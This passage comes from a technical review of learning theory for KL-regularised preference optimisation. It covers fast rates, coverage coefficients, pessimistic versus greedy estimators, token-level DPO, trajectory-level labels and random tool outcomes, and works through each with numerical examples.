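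The fast rate begins only when the shortfall drops below β. The table shows the shortfall that the formula gives at two temperatures if KC stays at 1,000.

| Samples | Shortfall at β = 0.1 | Shortfall at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

In practice, C usually rises as β falls, which makes low temperatures more expensive than the table suggests.

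Ji and colleagues reach this rate by applying the Gibbs formula to pessimistic reward estimates, which are lower confidence bounds like those in the clinic example. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better on every problem with the same K, C and β.

Their lower bound shows why K matters even when the penalty is weak. Suppose a prompt has 99 responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, and 33 of them tie for best. A policy that always gives the same one of these 33 has a coverage coefficient of 99. The Gibbs policy spreads its probability over all 33, so its coefficient is at most 3, however small β is. A low C doesn't make the problem easy, because the learner still has to separate the 33 best responses from 66 slightly worse ones.

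Learners that collect their own data face a similar split. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies their total loss over T rounds with K actions. The unavoidable loss grows as √(KT) when the penalty is weak, but only logarithmically in T when it is strong.

### Why penalties need different coverage

Counting prompt–response pairs doesn't work for text, where K is far too large. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead assume that the true reward belongs to a known class of functions. The sample size then depends on log N, the logarithm of the class's effective size, and on a coverage measure that allows for generalisation between similar responses.

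They also compare penalties. In the earlier formula for f-divergences, β f′(u) equals the reward minus a constant that depends on the prompt, where u is the optimal policy's probability ratio. Raising the estimated reward of one response by a small amount δ therefore changes its ratio by about δ/(β f″(u)), ignoring the change in the constant. Where f has little curvature, a small error in the estimated reward can change the response's probability a lot.

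| Penalty | f(u) | Curvature f″(u) | Curvature at u = 10 | Coverage factor in the guarantee | Pessimistic estimates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | ½(u − 1)² | 1 | 1 | None | No |
| Reverse KL | u log u | 1/u | 0.1 | C | Yes |
| Forward KL | −log u | 1/u² | 0.01 | C² | Yes |

For the reverse KL, Zhao and colleagues show that the shortfall is at most the average of (r̂ − r)²/β under an intermediate policy, which is the Gibbs policy for some weighted average of the true and learned rewards. The weights are unknown, and the intermediate policy may favour responses that the data barely cover.

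In the earlier example, one response in a million has a mistaken reward of 2. If all true rewards are 0, the learned policy at β = 0.1 loses about 1.4 in regularised score, even though single-policy coverage is perfect because π* is the reference policy.

Pessimism rules this case out if the learner lowers its estimates until r̂ is below r for every response. Moving from the true reward to the learned one then shifts probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The average squared error is therefore largest under π*, so the data need to cover only π*. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the required sample size must grow in proportion to C in the worst case, so good coverage of π* is necessary as well as sufficient for a good guarantee.

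Penalties such as chi-squared do not need pessimism because the function f that defines them is strongly convex, meaning its curvature never falls below some positive number α. The shortfall is then at most the average of (r̂ − r)²/(αβ) under the reference policy, which generated the data. The learner can therefore fit the reward by least squares and maximise the penalised score without lowering any estimates. This takes about log N/(αβε) samples, with no coverage coefficient, and a lower bound matches it. In the example above, a chi-squared penalty would cut the loss from 1.4 to about 0.00002.

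Coverage no longer affects the number of samples needed because the penalty keeps even the best policy close to the reference, which makes the goal less ambitious.

Simulations fitted the theory. In two-armed bandits, the shortfall fell roughly in proportion to 1/n under both the KL and chi-squared penalties, but worse coverage increased it only under KL. Zhao and colleagues also compared an even and a skewed reference policy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With little data, the choice of reference policy affected the results under the KL penalty. This difference disappeared with fewer samples under chi-squared.

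### The forward KL

The forward KL, KL(π_ref || π), has less curvature at high ratios than the reverse KL. Its best policy is also different:

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add to one. In the three-reply example at β = 0.1, λ is about 2.02, and the policy gives "No" 2.5% of the time, "Yes, later" 2.9% and "Yes, now" 94.6%.

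Before 2026, the best guarantee for this goal required about 1/ε² samples and good coverage of every policy near the reference. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reduced the requirement to about KC²/(βε) samples for finite problems, with coverage of π* alone.

They couldn't reuse the proof for the reverse KL. With the forward KL, the error under the intermediate policy can rise or fall on the way from the true reward to the learned one, even when every estimate is pessimistic. They instead write the shortfall exactly in terms of the ratio π̂/π* and use pessimism to bound it by

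(2/β) Σ π_ref(y) (π*(y)/π_ref(y))² (r(y) − r̂(y))².

C² comes from the squared ratio. If π* makes a response ten times as likely as the reference policy does, its squared error counts 100 times as much as under the reference policy. For the reverse KL, it counts ten times as much.

The C² may be an artefact of the proof. The lower bound, K/(βε), matches the upper bound in ε, β and K but has no coverage factor, because its hard examples use a uniform reference policy. For problems with two actions, the forward-KL paper by Zhao and colleagues also proves that the number of samples needed returns to 1/ε² scaling when the penalty is weak.

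The result requires a reference policy that gives every response some probability. Unlike the reverse KL, the forward KL stays finite when a policy assigns probability to a response that the reference never gives, so it can't rule out responses that never appear in the data.

### Can a greedy learner do as well?

A greedy learner treats its reward estimates as correct and applies the Gibbs formula to them. Wu, Yang and colleagues prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) that a greedy learner can also achieve the 1/ε rate from preference comparisons. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the Gibbs formula can't change any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β). Data that covers the reference policy well therefore gives at least some coverage of every policy the learner might choose.

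The guarantee pays for this with an exponential factor. For Bradley–Terry preferences, the number of comparisons is at least

6 exp(2/β + 1) C′ log(N/δ) / (βε),

where C′ measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy, N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The exponential is about 20 at β = 1, 148 at β = 0.5 and 1.3 billion at β = 0.1. For general preferences, which may contain cycles, one term in the bound grows as exp(8/β).

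Wu and colleagues tested greedy learning only at β = 1, in small online problems with six actions. Its total loss was only slightly higher than that of methods that deliberately explore. The theory already predicts a modest loss at this temperature.

The greedy approach can fail badly at low temperatures. Suppose one response has a reference probability of 50% and succeeds 75% of the time. A thousand rare responses share the other 50%, and each succeeds half the time. In a dataset of 2,000 responses, each rare response appears about once, and about 24% of them have a perfect record by luck. At β = 0.05, the greedy learner gives these lucky responses at least 97% of its probability, while π* gives the common response 99%. This lowers the regularised score by about 0.3.

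Ji and colleagues' algorithm avoids this mistake. For 95% confidence, it subtracts about 0.2 from the common response's estimate and more than 6 from an estimate based on one record.

More data would eventually fix the greedy policy on this problem. But Liu proves that, for any large dataset and a low enough temperature, greedy learning fails on some similar problem with more rare responses, even though the data cover π* well. Whether pessimism is necessary at high temperatures is still unknown. In one of Liu's high-temperature simulations, the greedy estimator did better than the pessimistic ones.

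### Games without pessimism

When people's preferences contain cycles, developers can look for a Nash equilibrium between two policies. Each policy is scored on how often its responses are preferred to the other's, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. At the equilibrium, neither policy can improve its score by changing if the other stays fixed.

Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, estimate the payoffs by least squares and compute the equilibrium of the estimated game. The shortfall shrinks as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for earlier pessimistic methods. The proof starts from the same KL identity, which here says that a policy loses β times its KL divergence from the best reply to its opponent. A small change in the opponent's policy also changes the best reply only slightly, so the shortfall again depends on the squares of the reward errors.

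The data must cover every policy that one player could adopt while the other plays its equilibrium policy. This requirement is much stronger than covering the equilibrium alone. The result therefore removes pessimism from the algorithm, but it doesn't show that a learner can learn without broad data.

*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) extends the approach to m players whose interests may partly align. The data must cover any deviation by one player while the others follow the reference policy. Developers know the reference policy, so they can check this condition more easily than one that involves an unknown equilibrium. The rate for Nash equilibria is again 1/n, with an extra factor of exp(m/β). For two players, that factor is about 7.4 at β = 1 and 485 million at β = 0.1.

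Finding a Nash equilibrium can also take too much computation. Chen and Zhang give a practical algorithm for a looser kind of equilibrium, in which players may coordinate their actions, but its statistical rate is only 1/√n. In their proof, the first-order reward errors cancel when players choose independently, but not when they coordinate.

### How can KL be efficient and still too weak?

These fast rates seem to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation because the two results use different measures of success. The fast rates apply, at a fixed β, to the gap between the learned policy's regularised score and the best possible regularised score. Huang and colleagues leave the penalty out of their measure and compare the policy's true reward with that of any policy that the data cover.

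The Gibbs policy has the best possible regularised score, but its expected reward can still be well below the maximum. In the three-reply example at β = 1, it is 0.65 below that of always answering "Yes, now". More data can't close this gap, because the penalty causes it.

A policy with the best regularised score can have an expected reward up to β KL(π_c || π_ref) below that of a comparison policy π_c. To reduce this gap as the data grow, developers have to lower β. Suppose they want an expected reward within 0.01 of that of a policy whose KL from the reference is 5. If they allow half of that shortfall for the penalty, they need β = 0.001. This β is below ε, so the one-step formula becomes KC/ε². If KC is still 1,000, they again need on the order of ten million samples.

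The same thing happens with the schedule for χPO, which shrinks β in proportion to 1/√n. With this β, the fast rate, KC/(βn), gives a shortfall that shrinks only as 1/√n.

Pessimism accounts for the rest of the apparent conflict. Ji and colleagues use a KL penalty together with estimates that are deliberately too low, whereas DPO uses the penalty alone. A short argument shows why the combination also works for true reward:

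1. If r̂ never exceeds r, the true regularised score of π̂ is at least its score under r̂.
2. Since π̂ maximises the score under r̂, that score is at least the score of π_c under r̂.
3. The score of π_c under r̂ is its true expected reward, minus β KL(π_c || π_ref), minus the average of r − r̂ under π_c.

The true reward of π̂ therefore falls short of that of π_c by at most

β KL(π_c || π_ref) + E[r − r̂], averaged over π_c.

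Both terms depend only on π_c, so the data don't have to cover the other policies the learner might have chosen. The rate is slower because the reward error now enters directly instead of as a square. The pessimistic estimates provide the protection, though the KL penalty is compatible with this guarantee. In χPO, the chi-squared penalty provides the protection instead.

The right measure depends on why developers use the penalty. If they would lower β once they had a perfect reward model, the penalty is only a safeguard, and they should judge the policy by its true reward. If they would keep β the same, they value closeness to the reference itself, perhaps because it preserves varied writing or skills that the reward leaves out, and they should use the regularised score.

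True reward is the better measure for most preference learning. Developers usually choose β by testing which model gives better answers, and users don't benefit directly from a small KL. The comparisons of summaries and chat responses in earlier sections also counted wins without subtracting a penalty. A fast rate at fixed β means that a learner quickly approaches the compromise β defines, but developers still have to find out whether that compromise produces the responses they want.

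## What changes when a response is many decisions instead of one?

Treating each token of a plain-text response as a decision doesn't change the optimal policy, as the three-reply example showed. It does add a way to interpret log-ratios, and it raises a new question about how much we can learn from labels on whole responses. But when responses include search results or other tool outputs that the model doesn't control, DPO's derivation fails, and the reference policy's data can cover the optimal policy much less well.

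### DPO at the level of tokens

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the DPO loss from the soft Bellman equations. With deterministic transitions and γ = 1, these equations give

β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s),

where s′ is the text after adding token a. A token's log-ratio, times β, is therefore its immediate reward plus the change in soft value. When we add these equations along a response, every intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, which leaves the total reward minus the soft value of the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that soft value, so it cancels from their comparison and the usual DPO loss remains.

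For a three-token example, suppose "Yes, now" is followed by a third word, and the reference policy gives "gladly" and "reluctantly" equal probability. "Yes, now, gladly" has a reward of 2.5, and "Yes, now, reluctantly" has a reward of 1. The rewards for "No" and "Yes, later" are still 0 and 1. The table goes through "Yes, now, gladly" token by token at β = 1.

| Token | Soft value before | Soft value after | Reward | Log-ratio |
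|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1.03 | 1.53 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "now" | 1.53 | 2.01 | 0 | 0.48 |
| "gladly" | 2.01 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.49 |

The log-ratios add up to 1.47, which is 2.5 − 1.03. If the last word is "reluctantly", its log-ratio is −1.01 and the total is −0.03. The log-ratios of "Yes" and "now" stay the same, because they depend on how the optimal policy would continue, not on how this reply ends.

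### What whole-response labels determine

If comparisons cover every response that the reference policy can give, they determine the Gibbs policy and therefore every token's log-ratio. A learner could work out the value of 0.49 for "gladly" without seeing labels for individual words.

The comparisons can't determine the reward for each token. For example, a reward of 1 for starting with "Yes" and another 1.5 for "gladly" gives all four replies the same totals as before. More generally, we can add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each token's reward, where Φ is any function of the text that equals zero for finished responses. This changes the totals of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, so it affects neither the optimal policy nor the preferences, as Rafailov and colleagues show. We can therefore use whole-response labels to identify which tokens improved a response's prospects, but not which tokens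 earned the reward.

Real datasets determine much less. A comparison between "Yes, now, gladly" and "No" only provides information about how the sum of the first response's three log-ratios compares with the log-ratio of "No". DPO's update gives all three words the same weight, whether or not each one helped. A comparison between "Yes, now, gladly" and "Yes, now, reluctantly" isolates the last word, because the shared words cancel. Without such comparisons, the network has to generalise from other responses. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) argues that the token-level optimum is hard to reach in practice because the labels contain no preferences between partial responses.

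Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on TL;DR and examined whether it assigned credit to individual tokens. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38k to 250k, and replaced "entry level position" with "management position". The implicit rewards changed mainly at the incorrect words. This is encouraging, but it is a hand-picked example, and they didn't measure how often the model locates errors correctly.

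The researchers also tested whether the DPO policy's probabilities could guide a search. In theory, the most likely partial response under the optimal policy also has the highest sum of reward, reference log-probability and future soft value. Beam search, which keeps several likely partial responses at each step, improved win rates by 10–15% when it kept five. When it kept more, summaries became much longer and win rates fell, which the researchers interpret as overoptimisation. The improvement fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because beam search can also help models that have had no preference training.

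### The cost of one label per trajectory

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) study how much harder it is to learn from fixed data when each trajectory has one label at the end instead of a reward at every step. A behaviour policy produces n trajectories of H steps, and each step has a hidden reward between 0 and 1. The learner receives one noisy label per trajectory, which on average equals the total reward. The goal is to maximise total reward, without a KL penalty.

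The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all steps, of how often the best policy reaches a state and takes a given action there to how often the behaviour policy does. This can be much smaller than the corresponding ratio for whole trajectories. If a task has one state per step and two actions, and the behaviour policy chooses at random, C is at most 2, but the ratio for a 20-step trajectory can be about a million.

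OPAC learns a critic and per-step rewards whose sums fit the labels. Among the rewards and critics that fit the data well, it pessimistically favours those that lower the current policy's estimated value relative to the recorded actions. It then updates the policy with exponential weights. The learned policy's total reward falls short of the best policy's by at most about H²√(C/n), so OPAC needs about H⁴C/ε² trajectories to come within ε. This guarantee requires model classes that contain the true rewards and can represent the necessary value functions.

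A rough calculation explains the H². A label can range from 0 to H, so its noise can be about H. Estimating one step's reward from n labels then leaves an error of about H/√n, and the errors at all H steps can add up to H²/√n. Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence, even with deterministic transitions and C no larger than 2. The known lower bound with a reward at every step is H³/ε². With H = 100 and an allowed shortfall ε of 10, the two formulas give one million trajectories for whole-trajectory labels and 10,000 for step-level rewards, ignoring constants.

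Preferences between pairs of trajectories give the same H²√(C/n) times a factor that depends on the preference model. Ren and Xie assume Bradley–Terry preferences based on total reward and treat this factor as fixed. The factor could be large for long tasks, because when two trajectories have very different total rewards, the better one almost always wins, and the comparison gives little information about the size of the gap. At a gap of 20, the worse trajectory wins about once in 500 million comparisons.

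The guarantee also depends on the label being a sum. Suppose a trajectory succeeds only if every step is correct, as in a mathematical proof. Ren and Xie prove that an offline learner may then need a number of trajectories proportional to 2^H, even if C is at most 2. With two actions per step and random behaviour, nearly every trajectory fails, and the learner can't tell from a failure which step was wrong. Bringing the expected shortfall in success probability below one eighth takes at least 262,144 trajectories for H = 20 and about 280 trillion for H = 50.

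These results need care when applied to text. Xie and colleagues point out that step-level and trajectory-level coverage are the same for language models, because a text state contains all the previous tokens and covering the last token therefore means covering the whole response. If a reference policy chose each of 20 tokens correctly half the time, the coverage coefficient for the one correct answer would be about a million, so it would already reflect the difficulty. A model that solves 5% of its training problems is in a much better position, since one in 20 of its attempts is a complete example of success.

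### What goes wrong when outcomes are random

Tool use makes transitions random from the model's point of view. A model can choose to search the web, but it can't choose what the search returns. The soft Q-value must then use the average soft value of the possible next states. Along any particular trajectory, the log-ratios satisfy

sum of β × log-ratios = total reward − V*(s₀) + Σ (E[V*(s′)] − V*(s′)),

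where s₀ is the starting state. The last sum measures bad luck, because each term is positive when the next state is worse than average. It averages to zero, but it differs between trajectories, so it doesn't cancel when we compare two of them.

Suppose a model can search or answer from memory, and the reference policy does each half the time. Answering from memory earns a reward of 1. Searching earns 8 if it finds a useful page, which happens 20% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The average reward for searching is therefore 1.6, so the model should search somewhat more than half the time. The table shows what different methods would learn at β = 1 with unlimited data from the reference policy. The net score is expected reward minus the KL penalty.

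| Method | Chance of searching | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 1.30 |
| Optimal regularised policy | 65% | 1.34 |
| DPO | 41% | 1.23 |
| Weighted imitation of recorded returns | 99.5% | 0.93 |

DPO and weighted imitation both produce a worse policy than no training, but they err in opposite directions. DPO makes searching less likely because searches lose 59% of comparisons with answers from memory. The losses are small and the wins are large, but the policy has only one log-ratio for searching, which has to fit both. Weighted imitation makes searching too likely because it gives a useful search a weight of e⁸, or about 3,000, as if the model had chosen the result when it was only lucky.

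Xie and colleagues likewise believe that DPO is unsuitable for random transitions unless it is modified. Zhang notes that the whole-response Gibbs formula can change the probabilities of tool outcomes that the policy can't control. In the example, the formula would have the model find a useful page in 99% of all runs, which no policy can do.

A KL-regularised policy gradient avoids this problem by averaging over outcomes. In the token-level version of KLPO (the log-ratio regression), random tool outputs add noise, but Zhang proves that they don't change the average gradient.

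### Why reference data cover less

Random transitions also weaken a simple coverage guarantee. Suppose a task has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. If transitions are deterministic, the telescoping sum shows that the optimal policy makes each trajectory at most exp(H/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. If transitions are random, the sum also contains the luck terms, so this bound is no longer guaranteed.

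Liu illustrates this with a chain of states where an agent can continue or quit. Quitting earns nothing. Continuing leads half the time to a state worth H and half the time to the next state in the chain. The reference policy continues half the time. At β = H with a long horizon, the optimal policy continues about 67% of the time, because each attempt has an even chance of earning H. A path that continues 20 times without reaching the valuable state is about 350 times as likely under the optimal policy as under the reference policy, although exp(H/β) is only 2.7.

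Liu proves a weaker guarantee that still holds with random transitions. If an event has probability p under the optimal policy, its probability under the reference policy is at least

exp(−2.75H/β) × p^(1 + 6H/β).

The event can be any property of a trajectory, such as reaching a certain state. H is now the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is the average trajectory length when discounting is treated as a chance of stopping at each step. Liu calls this relation a power law because it raises the probability to a power. The table shows the minimum probability that the relation guarantees.

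| Temperature | Event with 10% probability under π* | Event with 0.1% probability under π* |
|---|---|---|
| β = 60H | 1 in 13 | 1 in 2,100 |
| β = 6H | 1 in 160 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| β = H | 1 in 160 million | 1 in 1.6 × 10²² |

At high temperatures, the reference data cover common events well and rare ones reasonably well. At β = H, the coverage guarantee is almost useless, even for events that happen 10% of the time. The true coverage can be much better than the guarantee, but Liu's chain shows that an exponent above 1 is sometimes unavoidable when β is at least H.

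### How the horizon affects sample size

Liu asks how many recorded steps an offline learner needs when both rewards and transitions are unknown. The symbols mean the same as in the one-step rate, except that K now counts state–action pairs. When ε is small, some problems require at least a constant times

KCH³ / (ε max{ε, β})

recorded steps. This is the one-step rate multiplied by H³, so doubling the horizon requires eight times as much data if everything else stays the same.

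The hard problems involve choices between two machines that each pay 1 per step until they break. We can trace the H³ in three steps:

1. A machine typically lasts about H steps. If the machines' chances of breaking at each step differ by Δ, their values differ by about H²Δ.
2. With a strong penalty, choosing between them wrongly costs about (H²Δ)²/β. To keep the loss below ε, the learner has to detect a difference of Δ = √(εβ)/H².
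3. Each machine breaks about once in H steps, so detecting that difference takes about 1/(HΔ²) observations. Substituting for Δ gives H³/(εβ).

Many such choices, each rare in the data, contribute the factors K and C.

Pessimistic soft value iteration matches this lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors, when β is at least 1.4H. The algorithm estimates each pair's average reward and next-state probabilities from the data, then repeatedly applies the soft Bellman equations. Each update subtracts a penalty that is larger for pairs with few samples or widely varying outcomes. Pairs that never appear in the data get a value of zero. Finally, the algorithm applies the Gibbs formula to the resulting Q-values.

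With pessimism, the data again need to cover only the optimal policy. Let Z be the total amount by which the algorithm underestimates the Q-values along a path, counting only errors introduced at each step. Liu uses the loss formula for whole paths to prove that the shortfall is at most twice the average of min{Z²/β, Z} over the optimal policy's paths. The squared term gives the fast rate.

The matching result assumes that state–action pairs are sampled independently from a fixed distribution. Trajectories from the reference policy are harder to analyse, and the guarantee for them can be worse by a factor of H. When β is at least 1.4H, the power law is enough to ensure that the algorithm can learn from these trajectories without a separate coverage assumption, and the number of steps required grows polynomially in 1/ε.

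Below 1.4H, Liu proves a rate with H⁴ instead of H³. The rate returns to H³ once the important pairs have enough samples, provided ε is at most about β.

### When lucky transitions mislead the learner

The plug-in estimator computes the optimal policy for the estimated rewards and transitions without any penalty. It is the many-step version of the greedy learner, and it fails on a many-step version of the earlier problem with one common response and many rare ones. Success now means reaching a good state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step. If a rare action appears once in the data and happens to reach that state, its estimated value is nearly H.

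When there are n recorded steps and about n/H rare actions, and the temperature is low enough, the expected loss is at least 9% of the largest possible future reward from that choice. Pessimistic soft value iteration avoids the mistake, and its loss on these problems approaches zero as n grows with H fixed.

This failure depends on uneven data. If the learner could sample every state–action pair equally often, the plug-in estimator would achieve the best possible rate.

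### How far the theorems reach for language models

The sample-size formula has little direct use for plain text. The next state is always known, so the learner doesn't have to estimate transitions, and K is far too large, as in the one-step problem. A language model can learn only because it generalises between similar texts, whereas Liu's analysis estimates each pair separately.

The formula is more relevant to agents with few distinct situations and actions, such as a booking system that returns one of a few status messages. Even there, the temperature condition is restrictive, because when β is at least 1.4H, the optimal policy can at most about double any action's probability in a given state. Developers usually want fine-tuning to change probabilities by much more than that.

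The loss formula, the bound on the loss from pessimism and the power law don't depend on the number of states, and they apply to problems of any finite size. The loss formula is exact at every temperature, but the power law becomes very weak at low temperatures. If H/β is 10, its exponent is 61, so developers would have to measure coverage in their own data instead of relying on the theorem.
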